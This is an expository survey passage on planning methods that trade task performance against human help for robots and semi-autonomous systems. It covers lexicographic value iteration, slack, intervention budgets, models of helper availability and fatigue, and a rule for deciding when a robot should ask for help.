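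In the delivery example, g = 1 and M = 2, so any positive λ below 0.5 reproduces the strict order. The true limit is 2, as the table shows, because NIGHT, the only plan with a lower task value, loses one point and saves half a minute compared with RECEPTION. Randomising between the two plans doesn't change this limit. A planner that switches from RECEPTION to NIGHT one time in a thousand loses a thousandth of the point and saves a thousandth of the half-minute, so the ratio of points lost to minutes saved stays the same.

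The guarantee requires a gap, which some problems don't have. Suppose a robot can slow down by any amount x, which loses x² points on the task and saves x minutes of help. A planner that strictly puts the task first never slows the robot down. A planner that maximises the weighted sum λx − x² slows it down by λ/2, however small the weight λ is. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), which covers motion planning for robots with physical limits on speed and turning, states more generally that a single number can encode a lexicographic order over whole-number costs, but that no function can do so when costs vary continuously.

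*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) approaches the same problem through the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A strict order violates this axiom. RECEPTION is better than LIFT, and LIFT is better than NIGHT, but no gamble between RECEPTION and NIGHT is exactly as good as LIFT. Even a tiny chance of NIGHT brings the expected value below 95, which makes the gamble worse than LIFT, while RECEPTION for certain is better than LIFT. The paper identifies a condition under which preferences in an MDP need a reward with two components instead of one.

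This doesn't contradict the argument for small weights. With λ = 0.1, a weighted sum ranks the gamble with a tiny chance of NIGHT above LIFT, which violates the strict order, but it still puts RECEPTION at the top. A planner needs only the best plan, so it can tolerate errors further down the list.

In practice, the designer also has to know g before solving the problem, or guess low. Planners that work by successive approximation add another difficulty, because they stop once their values are accurate to within some tolerance. If λ is so small that the whole penalty lies within this tolerance, the planner may break the tie the wrong way.

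### Lexicographic value iteration

A planner can avoid both obstacles by handling the objectives one after the other. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) showed how to do this with a small change to value iteration, the classic method for solving MDPs.

Ordinary value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state. It then computes, for each action a in each state s,

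Q(s, a) = the sum over next states s′ of T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where T is the probability of reaching s′ and R is the reward for doing so. The new value of the state is the highest Q among its actions. Repeating this brings the values closer and closer to the correct ones, and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

With two objectives, such as speed and then help, lexicographic value iteration has these steps:

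1. Run value iteration on the first objective alone, until its values settle.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose Q for the first objective is within η of the best.
3. Run value iteration on the second objective, choosing only among the actions that remain.
4. In each state, take the remaining action that is best for the second objective.

With a third objective, the planner would narrow the actions once more before step 4. If η is zero, the objectives are strictly ordered.

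The designer wants to say how much the whole task may lose, which is δ, but the algorithm needs a limit for each single decision, which is η. To connect them, imagine that the policy gives up as much as it may at every step. It loses η at the first decision. At the second it loses η again, which is worth γη at the start, then γ²η, and so on. The total is

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ).

To keep the total loss no larger than δ, Wray and colleagues set the loss allowed at each decision to η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.95 and a slack δ of 10 seconds, η is half a second. At each junction, a car may then choose a road that needs less human driving if it adds no more than half a second. However many such choices the car makes, they add at most 10 discounted seconds in total.

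Wray and colleagues describe this as a worst-case guarantee and note that users can relax it. The rule is strict. If a car encounters only one worthwhile detour, and that detour adds 4 seconds, the car cannot take it, even though 4 seconds is well within the slack.

### Orders that change with the state

The algorithm also lets the order of the objectives depend on the state. For example, an alert driver may want the fastest route, while a tired driver should drive as little as possible. The designer divides the states into groups, each with its own order. The algorithm solves one group at a time, holding the values of the other groups fixed, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Wray and colleagues prove that it converges, but only under an assumption about how errors spread from one group to another.

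They also prove that sometimes no single set of weights can reproduce such an order. Their example has two pairs of states. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state in the pair. In each pair, the first objective has priority in one state and the second has priority in the other. The correct policy is to stay in every state. With the rewards they chose, a weighted sum leads to staying in both states of one pair only if the first objective has a weight of exactly ⅓, and then only if ties are broken the right way. The other pair requires a weight of exactly ⅔, so no single weight works for both pairs.

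A driver's choices show the same conflict with less delicate numbers. Let λ be the most extra travel time, in minutes, worth accepting to avoid one minute of manual driving. When the driver is alert, speed comes first, so she should accept 10 more minutes at the wheel to arrive 1 minute earlier, which requires λ to be below 0.1. When she is tired, reducing her effort comes first, so the car should take a 30-minute detour to spare her 1 minute of driving, which requires λ to exceed 30. The proof doesn't rule out using one value of λ for alert drivers and another for tired ones, but the designer would then have to find both values.

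Wray and colleagues tested the algorithm on road maps of parts of ten American cities. Each state includes the last two junctions, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself, which it can do only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles an hour. An alert driver has a 0.1 chance of becoming tired at each step. The planner minimizes travel time first when the driver is alert and fatigue first when she is tired, with a slack of 10 seconds on travel time. On a map of streets near Boston Common, the resulting policy takes a fairly direct route while the driver is alert. Once she is tired, it takes a longer route on roads where the car can drive itself.

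| City | States | Weighted sum | Lexicographic, ordinary processor | Lexicographic, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 s | 3.3 s | 3.9 s |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99 s | 433 s | 30 s |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,236 s | 4,686 s | 159 s |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,522 s | 16,219 s | 526 s |

Over the ten cities, the lexicographic method took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as a weighted sum. A graphics processor, which can update many states at once, cut the time for New York from four and a half hours to nine minutes. So a lexicographic order is practical wherever a weighted sum is. The experiment gives less evidence about how much human help the method saves, because Wray and colleagues report run times and a sample policy but not the total minutes driven by hand. Their fatigue cost also leaves out almost all manual driving by an alert driver, so it measures one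 harmful kind of help rather than help in general.

In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein extended the method to problems where the planner cannot observe the state directly. Their cars first minimise travel time and then maximise autonomous driving time. This second objective is closer to reducing the need for human help in general.

State-dependent orders can keep a robot from ever finishing its task. Suppose a delivery robot prioritizes avoiding human help near the front desk and speed everywhere else. At the desk, it turns away to take a longer route that spares the receptionist. At the start of that route, speed comes first, and the fastest way is back past the desk. The robot goes back and forth forever, even though every place it visits is a live state from which a different policy would reach the office.

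Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, note that the 2015 method has no systematic way to resolve such conflicts. Their method computes a policy for each order as though it applied everywhere, then takes each state's action from the policy for the order that applies there. To find conflicts, it gives the goal a value of 1 and works backwards. Any state whose value stays at zero has no path to the goal. If it finds any, it recomputes the actions in the least important context, keeping the others fixed, and includes more important contexts only if the conflict persists. Rustagi and colleagues state that this always finds a policy without conflicts if one exists. In the example, the designer's ranking of the contexts would probably determine whether speed had to give way to help or the reverse.

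These methods now extend to several robots. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) applies the user's priorities during the search, and criticizes the many planners that generate a whole set of solutions and apply the priorities only afterwards. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026) infers the order of priorities from the context and then uses a similar search. It plans for each robot separately, looks for conflicts between the plans, and replans under added constraints until the conflicts are resolved. Minutes of help could be one of the costs in such a search, but a strict order alone would not capture the queueing delay that robots cause when they share a helper, unless the designer included that delay in the costs.

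### Slack for each decision or for the whole task

The cautious value of η causes a more serious problem than a refused detour. For the robot with four delivery plans and a slack of 1, minimising help within that slack gives NIGHT. But with γ = 0.95, lexicographic value iteration sets η to 0.05. If the robot chooses its plan in a single decision at the start, NIGHT loses a full point at that decision, so the algorithm discards it and returns RECEPTION. To get NIGHT, the designer would have to declare a slack of 20, although she is willing to lose only 1. As γ approaches 1, η approaches zero and the slack has almost no effect.

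Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), two of whom had helped develop the method, soon returned to it in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*. According to Miura and colleagues, that paper found that restricting actions one state at a time can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best. For example, the rule would discard NIGHT whether the only alternative needed an hour of somebody's time or a week.

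Their remedy is to apply the slack once, to the expected result from the start state. The planner minimises the first cost, adds δ to the result, and uses the sum as a budget for the first cost while minimising the second. An order with slack is therefore a series of budget problems in which the planner computes the budgets itself.

Linear programming, a standard technique, can solve each of these problems. Each unknown, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Expected travel time is the sum of these unknowns, each multiplied by the time its action takes, and expected help is a similar sum. A budget adds only one inequality. The solution gives the probability of each action in each state.

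Those probabilities matter because the best policy may have to randomise. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. One has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected second cost to 0.7. A policy that always does the same thing in the same state cannot use the slack, because it must always take the first path, so its second cost stays at 1. For the deliveries, a slack of 0.5 would produce an even mixture of RECEPTION and NIGHT.

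Miura and colleagues compared the two kinds of slack in a simulated search-and-rescue task. As they increased the slack, lexicographic value iteration jumped from one balance of time and fuel to another, while the new method shifted the balance gradually. The difference was smaller on simulated racetracks, where lexicographic value iteration gave more variable results but broadly similar costs. The local rule can therefore fail badly in principle, but it does little harm on some problems.

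Linear programming considers every state, including those the robot would never visit. Miura and colleagues therefore used a search that starts from the initial state and expands only promising parts of the problem. On one racetrack with about 75,000 states, one version of the search generated fewer than 2,000 of them and took 26 seconds, while linear programming took 362 seconds. But on another track, a basic version of the search was more than six times slower than linear programming. In the larger rescue problems, linear programming solved none of 30 random cases within an hour, while the search methods solved between 17 and 28.

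Unlike the older rule, the start-state rule can permit a very large loss in a rare situation, because it limits only the average loss. With a slack of 1, a plan may lose 100 points in a branch that occurs once in a hundred deliveries. Lexicographic value iteration would forbid this, because its guarantee holds from every state, including those in that branch. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a related method conservative because it checks the constraints from every possible starting state. Such conservatism is probably a waste for parcels, but it may be what the designer wants for a car with a tired driver.

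Randomising also makes the robot's choices harder to explain, a drawback that the mathematical model doesn't include. A receptionist who asks why the robot came to her today will not be satisfied to hear that it chose at random. Miura and colleagues accept that a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can be more useful when people need to interpret it. The best deterministic policy is much harder to find, though. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it exactly in reasonable time in every case.

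*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* (2024) shows that the problem becomes manageable if a near-optimal policy is acceptable. When rewards are non-negative, for example, its algorithm finds a near-optimal deterministic policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. It handles budgets that must hold on average, in every run, or at every moment of every run. It does not handle chance constraints, such as "no more than one delivery in twenty may need over five minutes of help", which the paper proves are hard even to approximate. This limitation matters because a manager would want that kind of constraint to limit RAMP's rare ten-minute takeovers.

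*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives another efficient approximation for problems with constraints. Its policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the history. If the method's first stage finds no candidates, no policy satisfies the constraints exactly, so a designer who has set an impossible help budget would find out before the robot started work.

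### Enforcing a limit on interventions

All these planners need a model of what each action leads to. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) tried budgets and penalties on software that learns by trial and error. In their experiments, the person performs the task and the machine assists by overriding the person's actions. They limited these overrides so that the user would keep as much control as possible. A system that tries to need less human help has the opposite aim, but it can use budgets and penalties to limit the person's interventions.

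The budget method allows a fixed number of interventions in each run. The number left is part of the state, so the machine can learn to save interventions for the moments that matter. When none are left, it must accept whatever the person does and loses reward if it still tries to intervene.

The penalty method has no fixed limit and subtracts λ from the reward for every intervention. A third version adjusts λ during learning to approach a target rate c′. After each step the program changes λ by

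α × (I − c′),

where I is 1 if the machine intervened and 0 if it did not, and α sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 0.1 and α = 0.01, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. The changes cancel out when the machine intervenes in one step out of ten.

Tan and colleagues tested the methods on two games. In Lunar Lander, where the goal is to land a spacecraft gently, they used four simulated pilots: one did nothing, one tended to repeat its last action, one sometimes acted at random, and one only steered towards the landing site. In Super Mario Bros., the simulated player made random mistakes. For every setting, they trained ten copies of the assistant and ran each for 100 games.

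The penalty method usually achieved the best scores with the fewest interventions. In Super Mario Bros. it came close to the best possible score while intervening in 21 per cent of steps. Its drawback is that somebody has to find a suitable λ for each game. The version that adjusts λ avoids this search, but it intervened often whatever the target, even when the target was zero. Its λ is still only a penalty, so the machine will intervene whenever the benefit outweighs that penalty. Tan and colleagues concede that this version doesn't suit a user who wants very few interventions.

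The budget method always stayed within its limit, by design, but did no better than an earlier method with three of the pilots and very badly with the one that repeated its actions. That pilot took much longer to land, so the budget ran out too early. A help budget could fail in the same way. If a robot may make two requests per delivery, it will run out of requests on a long delivery with five locked doors, however carefully it plans.

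Running out of requests is also more dangerous when the roles are reversed. Tan and colleagues' assistant can always fall back on the person, who is still playing, but a robot that has used up its requests can get stuck at a locked door that one more request would have opened. A planner that knows the budget in advance can avoid that door if there is another way in. If there isn't, the designer has to choose between exceeding the budget and abandoning the parcel. An order with slack avoids that choice because it ranks delivering the parcel above saving the request.

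## How should a planner model the people who help?

The delivery plans tie only if help always works. RECEPTION is worth 95 if the receptionist is at her desk and opens the gate, and RAMP is worth 95 if the operator frees the robot every time it gets stuck. A planner that models these people more realistically may not find a tie.

### The perfect helper

*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) gives the simplest mathematical model of a perfect helper. The robot receives no observations from the world, but in any state it can accept a fixed penalty to consult an "oracle", which tells it exactly which state it is in. The oracle may be a person or a very accurate sensor, and the model treats them the same.

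Human help can also make an impossible task possible. Andrés, de Barros and Delgado (2020) added requests for help to a planner for robots that would otherwise face an unavoidable dead end. If the person the plan relies on doesn't come, the robot may reach the dead end that the request was supposed to prevent.

Costen, Rigter and colleagues observe in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022) that planners designed to reduce human intervention typically don't model the human explicitly, and instead represent help as an action that always has the intended result. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein allow for the possibility that the driver of a semi-autonomous car may fail to respond to a handover, but they still assume that she drives perfectly once she has taken the wheel.

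This assumption can affect which plan the planner prefers. Suppose the receptionist is away for one delivery in ten. The robot then has to turn back and find another way, which reduces the value of the delivery to 80. RECEPTION is now worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5. Suppose also that the operator fails in one takeover in ten, and that a parcel left on the ramp is worth nothing. RAMP is then worth 0.8 × 96 + 0.18 × 91, or about 93.2. NIGHT needs no help and is worth 94, so the planner now prefers it to both, even without slack or a penalty for human help. RECEPTION is worth less than NIGHT whenever the receptionist is away more than one time in fifteen.

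### Availability and accuracy

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaces the oracle with the people who already work in a building. The robot sometimes loses track of its position and can ask someone in a nearby office where it is. The model gives each person a location and three numbers: availability α, the probability that the person answers; accuracy η, the probability that an answer is correct; and λ, the cost of asking. The probability of a correct answer is therefore α × η. A robot that ignores these numbers may take a short route on which nobody can help and fail to finish its task.

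Their test problem is small enough to work through by hand. A robot starts at a junction and chooses between actions B and C. B takes it to place 2 with probability 0.75 and to place 3 with probability 0.25, while C reverses these probabilities. The robot can't tell where it has arrived. At each place, one action earns 10 points and another loses 10, but the right action at one place is the wrong one at the other. A person at each place can tell the robot where it is, and the robot loses 1 point for each answer.

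If both people always answer correctly, B and C tie, because the robot earns 10 points on the task and uses one answer with either. But in one of the paper's settings, the person at place 2 answers 70 per cent of the time and the person at place 3 only 40 per cent, though neither gives wrong answers. A robot that gets no answer does best to assume that it is at the more likely place. After B, it assumes the wrong place if it is at place 3 and the person there doesn't answer, which has probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. After C, it assumes the wrong place if it is at place 2 and gets no answer, which has probability 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

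| First action | Task reward, perfect helpers | Answers used | Task reward, actual availability | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.625 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.475 |

C is better for the task and also needs less help, even though it usually takes the robot to the person who answers less often. An answer changes what the robot does only when the robot's own guess is wrong. If the guess is wrong after C, the robot is at place 2, where the more available person can correct it.

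Rosenthal and colleagues assign no penalty to an unanswered request because they assume it didn't bother anyone. They note that this lets the robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. The assumption is generous, since someone who hears the robot at the door and decides to ignore it may still have been bothered. They also assume that asking the same person again produces no new information, whereas a second reading from a noisy sensor often does.

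The robot can learn α and η while it works. It occasionally tries actions that its current plan doesn't recommend, records the answers, and replans only when a statistical test shows that the answers differ significantly from what it expected. In a simulation that began with both availabilities set to zero, the estimates after 5,000 runs were 67 and 41 per cent, close to the true values of 70 and 40. The estimates may never become exact, because a lost robot that gets no answer can't be sure who didn't reply.

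### Finding someone to press the lift button

A helper can quickly tell a robot where it is without leaving her desk, but she has to be at the lift to press its button. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied this problem with the CoBots, wheeled robots that carried objects and messages around a university building but had no arms. A CoBot could wait by the lift for someone who was already going to use it, or it could fetch someone from an office. Waiting might take a long time, while fetching someone interrupted their work.

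In an initial survey of 50 people, most wanted the robot to look for somebody at the place where it needed help before going to an office, if somebody might be there (60 per cent for the lift and 80 per cent for the coffee machine). Most would walk up to 15 metres to help. Their willingness also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked them, and how often it had asked that week.

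People also disliked making an unnecessary trip. If nobody else was at the lift when they arrived, 69 per cent were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47 per cent if somebody else had turned up in the meantime. Requesting an unnecessary trip would therefore make the robot's next request less likely to succeed. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, likewise warn that a robot can annoy people by asking too often or at the wrong times.

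The CoBot's planner used these findings to compare offices. For each office, it calculated

travel there + α × [asking + w × (walk back + u × U + (1 − e) × F) + (1 − w) × K] + (1 − α) × K.

Here α is the probability that the person is in, w that she agrees to help, and e that she knows how. U is the cost if somebody else is already at the lift, which has probability u. F is the cost of a failed attempt, including another search, and K is the cost of trying elsewhere. Calculating K exactly would mean considering every order of visiting the remaining offices, so Rosenthal and Veloso replaced further searches with a fixed cost higher than that of any successful request.

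Suppose one office is 20 seconds from the lift and its occupant is in and willing to help half the time. Another is 60 seconds away, but its occupant helps 95 per cent of the time. If K is 300 seconds and we ignore interruption, unnecessary trips and mistakes, the expected total is 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 300 = 180 seconds for the near office and 60 + 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 132 seconds for the far one. The robot should go to the far office, although a planner that assumed perfect helpers would choose the near one.

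The robot also has to decide how long to wait at the lift before going to the offices for help. When Rosenthal and Veloso modelled arrivals as random, the robot never left the lift under the resulting plan. They then used the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how often she will ski rents until she has spent the price of a pair of skis, and then buys them. If fetching someone takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes. In the worst case, this takes twice as long as going to the offices at once.

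They tested this rule in a simulation of four hallways with 28 offices. They had observed in the real building that somebody used the lift about every 5 minutes on one floor and every 10 minutes on another. A robot that only waited took 5 minutes on average to find help on the busier floor and 10 on the quieter one. A robot that always went straight to the offices almost always found help in under 3 minutes. The combined method took longer than going straight to the offices but less time than waiting, and it visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20 per cent fewer on the quieter one. Those savings are plausible because, if people arrive independently at random, somebody will appear within three minutes 45 per cent of the time on the busier floor and 26 per cent on the quieter one.

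In the building itself, a CoBot that only waited at the lift completed 66 deliveries between floors and waited one minute on average. Rosenthal and Veloso explain that people were curious about the robot and often followed it around. In a later, preliminary trial of the combined method, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone. They compare this favourably with the expected 5 to 10 minutes, but they don't report how many offices it visited. The trials show most clearly that people's availability can change, so a planner that had learned it in the first week would have greatly overestimated the help available later.

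### A helper whose condition is hidden

A robot can often find out whether an office is occupied, as the CoBots did with occupancy sensors, but it is harder to find out whether an operator is tired or unskilled. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib's road planner modeled drivers as becoming tired at random but assumed that the car could detect this, an assumption that Costen and colleagues later removed.

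Their model is a mixed-observability MDP, in which the planner observes only part of the state. It observes the environment, such as a drone's position and which photographs it has taken, but not the operators' performance states, such as "alert" and "tired". For each operator and performance state, the model specifies how likely every outcome is when that operator is in control. The planner's only action is to choose who controls the system next. An operator may be a person or a program, and the planner treats both the same way.

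How an operator's performance state changes may depend on whether they are in control. The model therefore has an "active" version of each operator, which describes the changes while they are in control, and a "dormant" version, which describes the changes while they are not. For example, a tired driver might recover while the car drives itself, or a resting operator might lose concentration.

The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each of the operator's possible performance states. After every action, it compares what happened with what an operator in each state would probably have done, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It uses only the outcomes of the work as evidence, so it doesn't need an eye-tracking camera or a questionnaire.

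In Costen and colleagues' example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four points. An alert person takes a good photograph with probability 0.9, the machine with probability 0.6, and a tired person with probability 0.3. Every retake uses 20 units of petrol. If the probability of success is p, the expected number of failures before a success is (1 − p)/p.

| Who takes the photographs | Success | Expected retakes | Expected cost of retakes |
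|---|---|---|---|
| Alert person | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| Machine | 0.6 | 0.67 | 13.3 |
| Tired person | 0.3 | 2.33 | 46.7 |

A planner that assumes the person is always alert will always choose him over the machine. If he is tired, that choice uses 33 more units of petrol per photograph than the machine would, and it also takes up his time.

Let b be the probability that the person is alert. For a single photograph, his probability of success is 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b, which is greater than the machine's 0.6 only if b is above one half. If he has to continue until he gets a good photograph, his expected cost is 2.2b + 46.7(1 − b), which is below the machine's 13.3 only if b is above three quarters. A planner that can take control back after one bad photograph can therefore rely on him at a lower b.

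The person starts out alert. He has a one-half chance of becoming tired within n tasks, so his chance of staying alert through any one task is (½)^(1/n), or about 0.906 when n = 7. Suppose he keeps taking bad photographs. The first is no evidence that he is tired, because he was certainly alert when he took it. The planner's probability that he is alert, b, falls to 0.91 only because the work may have tired him. The second bad photograph lowers b to 0.52, which is just high enough to justify another attempt if only the next photograph matters. The third lowers it to 0.12, and the machine should take over. If the second photograph had been good, b would have been 0.88.

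Costen and colleagues compared their planner, which learns from how well the person does, with two simpler ones in 2,000 simulations. One assumed that the person always tires after a fixed number of tasks. The other assumed that the person tires at random, but estimated their condition without using their results. Costen and colleagues' planner used the least petrol. When every planner had the correct average rate of fatigue, the differences were small, with petrol use ranging from roughly 520 to 545 units.

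The difference was much larger when the planners assumed the wrong rate. They used n = 7, while the true value varied from 1 to 13. When the person tired sooner than expected, the planner with the fixed schedule kept giving him control and used far more petrol. The other planner detected the failures and stopped handing over. This result probably matters more in practice, since designers will rarely know how quickly a particular operator tires.

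The other experiment used the computer game Angry Birds, in which players catapult birds at pigs hidden in a structure. For each of five shots, the planner chose between a machine player and a "human" whose skill was high or low for the whole game. With an even mixture of good and bad players, a planner that learned from each shot hit more pigs than one that treated every human as average. When the players were all good or all bad, the two planners did about equally well because there was nothing to learn. A planner that wrongly expected an even mixture did not do significantly worse than one that knew the true proportions.

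No people took part in either experiment. The tired drone operator was a set of probabilities, and the Angry Birds "humans" were two programs, one of which had won a competition for such programs. Costen and colleagues built the performance models for the game from 150 recorded games by each program at a known level of skill. Modelling real people this way would require similar records from operators known to be alert and others known to be tired. Real tiredness also comes in degrees, and people who notice their own mistakes may start to concentrate harder.

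### Saving the operator for later

The drone planner minimises only petrol use, with no penalty for using the person's time. It still gives him less work once he is probably tired, because using less human help is then better for the task.

Fatigue can also be a reason to use less help while the person is still alert. Suppose the drone has one ordinary photograph to take and then a difficult one, at which the machine succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. The person's chances are the same for both. If he takes the ordinary photograph, he saves 13.3 − 2.2 = 11.1 units of petrol. But if this makes him tired, the difficult photograph will use 44.4 more units than if he were alert, and he will still be a better choice than the machine, whose retakes would use 80.

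With n = 7, a single attempt has a 0.094 probability of tiring him, so the expected loss is about 4 units and he should take both photographs. With n = 2, the probability is 0.29 and the expected loss is about 13 units, so the machine should take the ordinary one. These figures leave out the extra fatigue from retaking the ordinary photograph, which would strengthen the case for sparing him. A planner that planned only one photograph ahead would assign him both in either case.

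The drone model doesn't let a tired operator recover. If rest helped, the planner would have another reason to keep him out of some tasks. The dormant version of the operator could represent recovery, but someone would first have to measure how quickly real operators recover.

### One uncertain operator and several robots

Several robots that share an operator can also share what they learn about her. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) uses bidding to decide which robot she helps. Her skill is unknown but doesn't change. At each step, every robot estimates how much better it would do with her help than without it, and bids that amount. The robot with the highest positive bid gets her help while the others continue alone, and all the robots update a common belief about her from the result.

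A robot that considers only its own task will bid too little when the result would be useful to the other robots. Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for requests expected to reduce uncertainty about the operator, which they measure by variance. Suppose her probability of success could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The variance is then 1/12, or about 0.083. One attempt reduces it to 0.056, whether she succeeds or fails. A second attempt reduces it to about 0.042 on average, which is half as large a reduction as the first, so the bonus is largest when the robots know least about her.

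In a test with two robots and ten tasks each, the bidding system did as well as a planner that considered both robots together when the bonus had a moderate weight. The robots learned too little about the operator if the weight was too low and neglected their tasks if it was too high. With two robots, the bidding system took 2 minutes per decision and the joint planner took 10.5. With three robots, the joint planner took about 193 minutes.

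In the other test, four simulated robots travelled through a city. A robot that failed on a stretch of road could not continue until the operator intervened. Costen and colleagues compared their system with an earlier method that assumes the operator's success rates are known. The average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the earlier method. In a more general version with two to eight robots, bidding did better at every team size, although each robot did worse as more shared the operator.

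These results don't show that bidding reduces the operator's workload. The penalty was only 0.75 points for her help but 2 for a robot's own attempt, so the scoring did little to discourage requests to her. The bonus can even lead a robot to request help it doesn't need. A planner that only minimised help would omit those requests, and the robots might then keep sending their hardest problems to someone who can't solve them.

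### Help that depends on earlier help

An operator's availability can change during a task. Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2021), in *Optimizing Requests for Support in Context-Restricted Autonomy*, considered machines that may act alone only in some contexts. According to Shekhar and colleagues, the 2021 model includes the probability that support is available. A planner using this model can choose when to need help as well as how much. Suppose a hospital robot needs a supervisor's approval to enter one corridor, and the supervisor answers 90% of requests before five o'clock but only 30% afterwards. The robot should visit that corridor first, even if this makes its round slightly longer.

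Shekhar and colleagues object that this model doesn't let the person's engagement depend on what the machine does. The supervisor may leave at five regardless, but she may also stop paying attention because the robot hasn't contacted her for an hour. *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) likewise makes a robot's decision to ask for help depend on its supervisor's trust.

Shekhar and colleagues propose a framework in which the state includes an "interaction context" as well as the state of the task. This context records who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether the work is proceeding normally or recovering from a problem. The planner can then predict how asking, waiting or acting alone will affect the person's later engagement. If her engagement is declining, the planner may delay an action, ask her to confirm it, or go ahead without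 her. They state that the result is still an ordinary MDP, which value iteration can solve. Their paper is an extended abstract that leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version, so it provides no evidence that the resulting plans work better.

Researchers would also have to measure engagement. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* describes an experiment in which people alternated between steering a robot and monitoring it while they did another task. The experiment measured workload, situational awareness, collisions and completion times. Such measurements could show how quickly a person's attention declines when a robot doesn't ask for her help.

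Suppose an operator who has heard nothing for an hour responds promptly half the time, while one who has recently answered a short question does so nine times in ten. A slow response lowers the task score by 10 points. If the robot is certain to need the operator at a difficult crossing, asking her a short question beforehand gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. If it has only a 5 per cent chance of needing her, the question gains 0.2 points on average.

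A planner whose model leaves out engagement assigns no benefit to the question. If it puts the task first and reducing human help second, it will drop the question as unnecessary help, and the operator will then be inattentive half the time. If the model includes engagement, the same strict order keeps the question both when the robot is certain to need her and when it probably won't. With a slack of half a point, the planner would keep the question only in the first case.

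## How does a system decide whether to ask?

A planner can arrange some requests in advance, as when it sends a robot to a gate that only the receptionist can open. Other requests arise from uncertainty during the task. Suppose a delivery robot stands between two unmarked doors and estimates a 90 per cent chance that the parcel belongs behind the left one. It can deliver the parcel there or ask somebody first.

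### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the robot is right if it acts alone, and h the probability that it is right if it follows the helper's answer. A correct delivery gains R points, a wrong one loses L, and a question costs c. The expected results are

acting alone: pR − (1 − p)L

asking: hR − (1 − h)L − c.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (h − p)(R + L) − c, so the robot should ask if

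(h − p)(R + L) > c.

With R = 100, L = 50 and p = 0.9, acting alone is worth 90 − 5 = 85. A perfect helper raises this to 100, so a question is worth up to 15 points. A helper who is right 95 per cent of the time raises it to 92.5, so a question is worth up to 7.5. If each minute of the helper's time subtracts 2 points, the robot should ask this helper only if the question takes less than 3.75 minutes. The robot should not ask a helper who is right less than 90 per cent of the time, even if the answer takes no time.

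The value of asking depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the robot's confidence. If the parcel contains medicine and a wrong delivery loses 500 points, asking the same 95 per cent helper the same question is worth 0.05 × 600 = 30 points, even though the robot is as sure of the door as before.

The rule also assumes that the robot must deliver the parcel. With p = 0.2, delivering on its own guess is worth 20 − 40 = −20 points, so a robot that can return the parcel to the depot for 0 points should do that rather than guess. The formula values the question at 0.75 × 150 = 112.5 points, but asking is worth only 92.5 points more than returning to the depot.

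The rule leaves out any effect of the question on the helper's later attention. It also needs a good estimate of p, which is hard to get from a language model. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.97 but it is right 90 per cent of the time. With h = 0.95, the formula gives −0.02 × 150 = −3, so the robot never asks, although each question would be worth 7.5 points.

### From confidence scores to a question

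Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If somebody tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl the person means. KnowNo decides in four steps:

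1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
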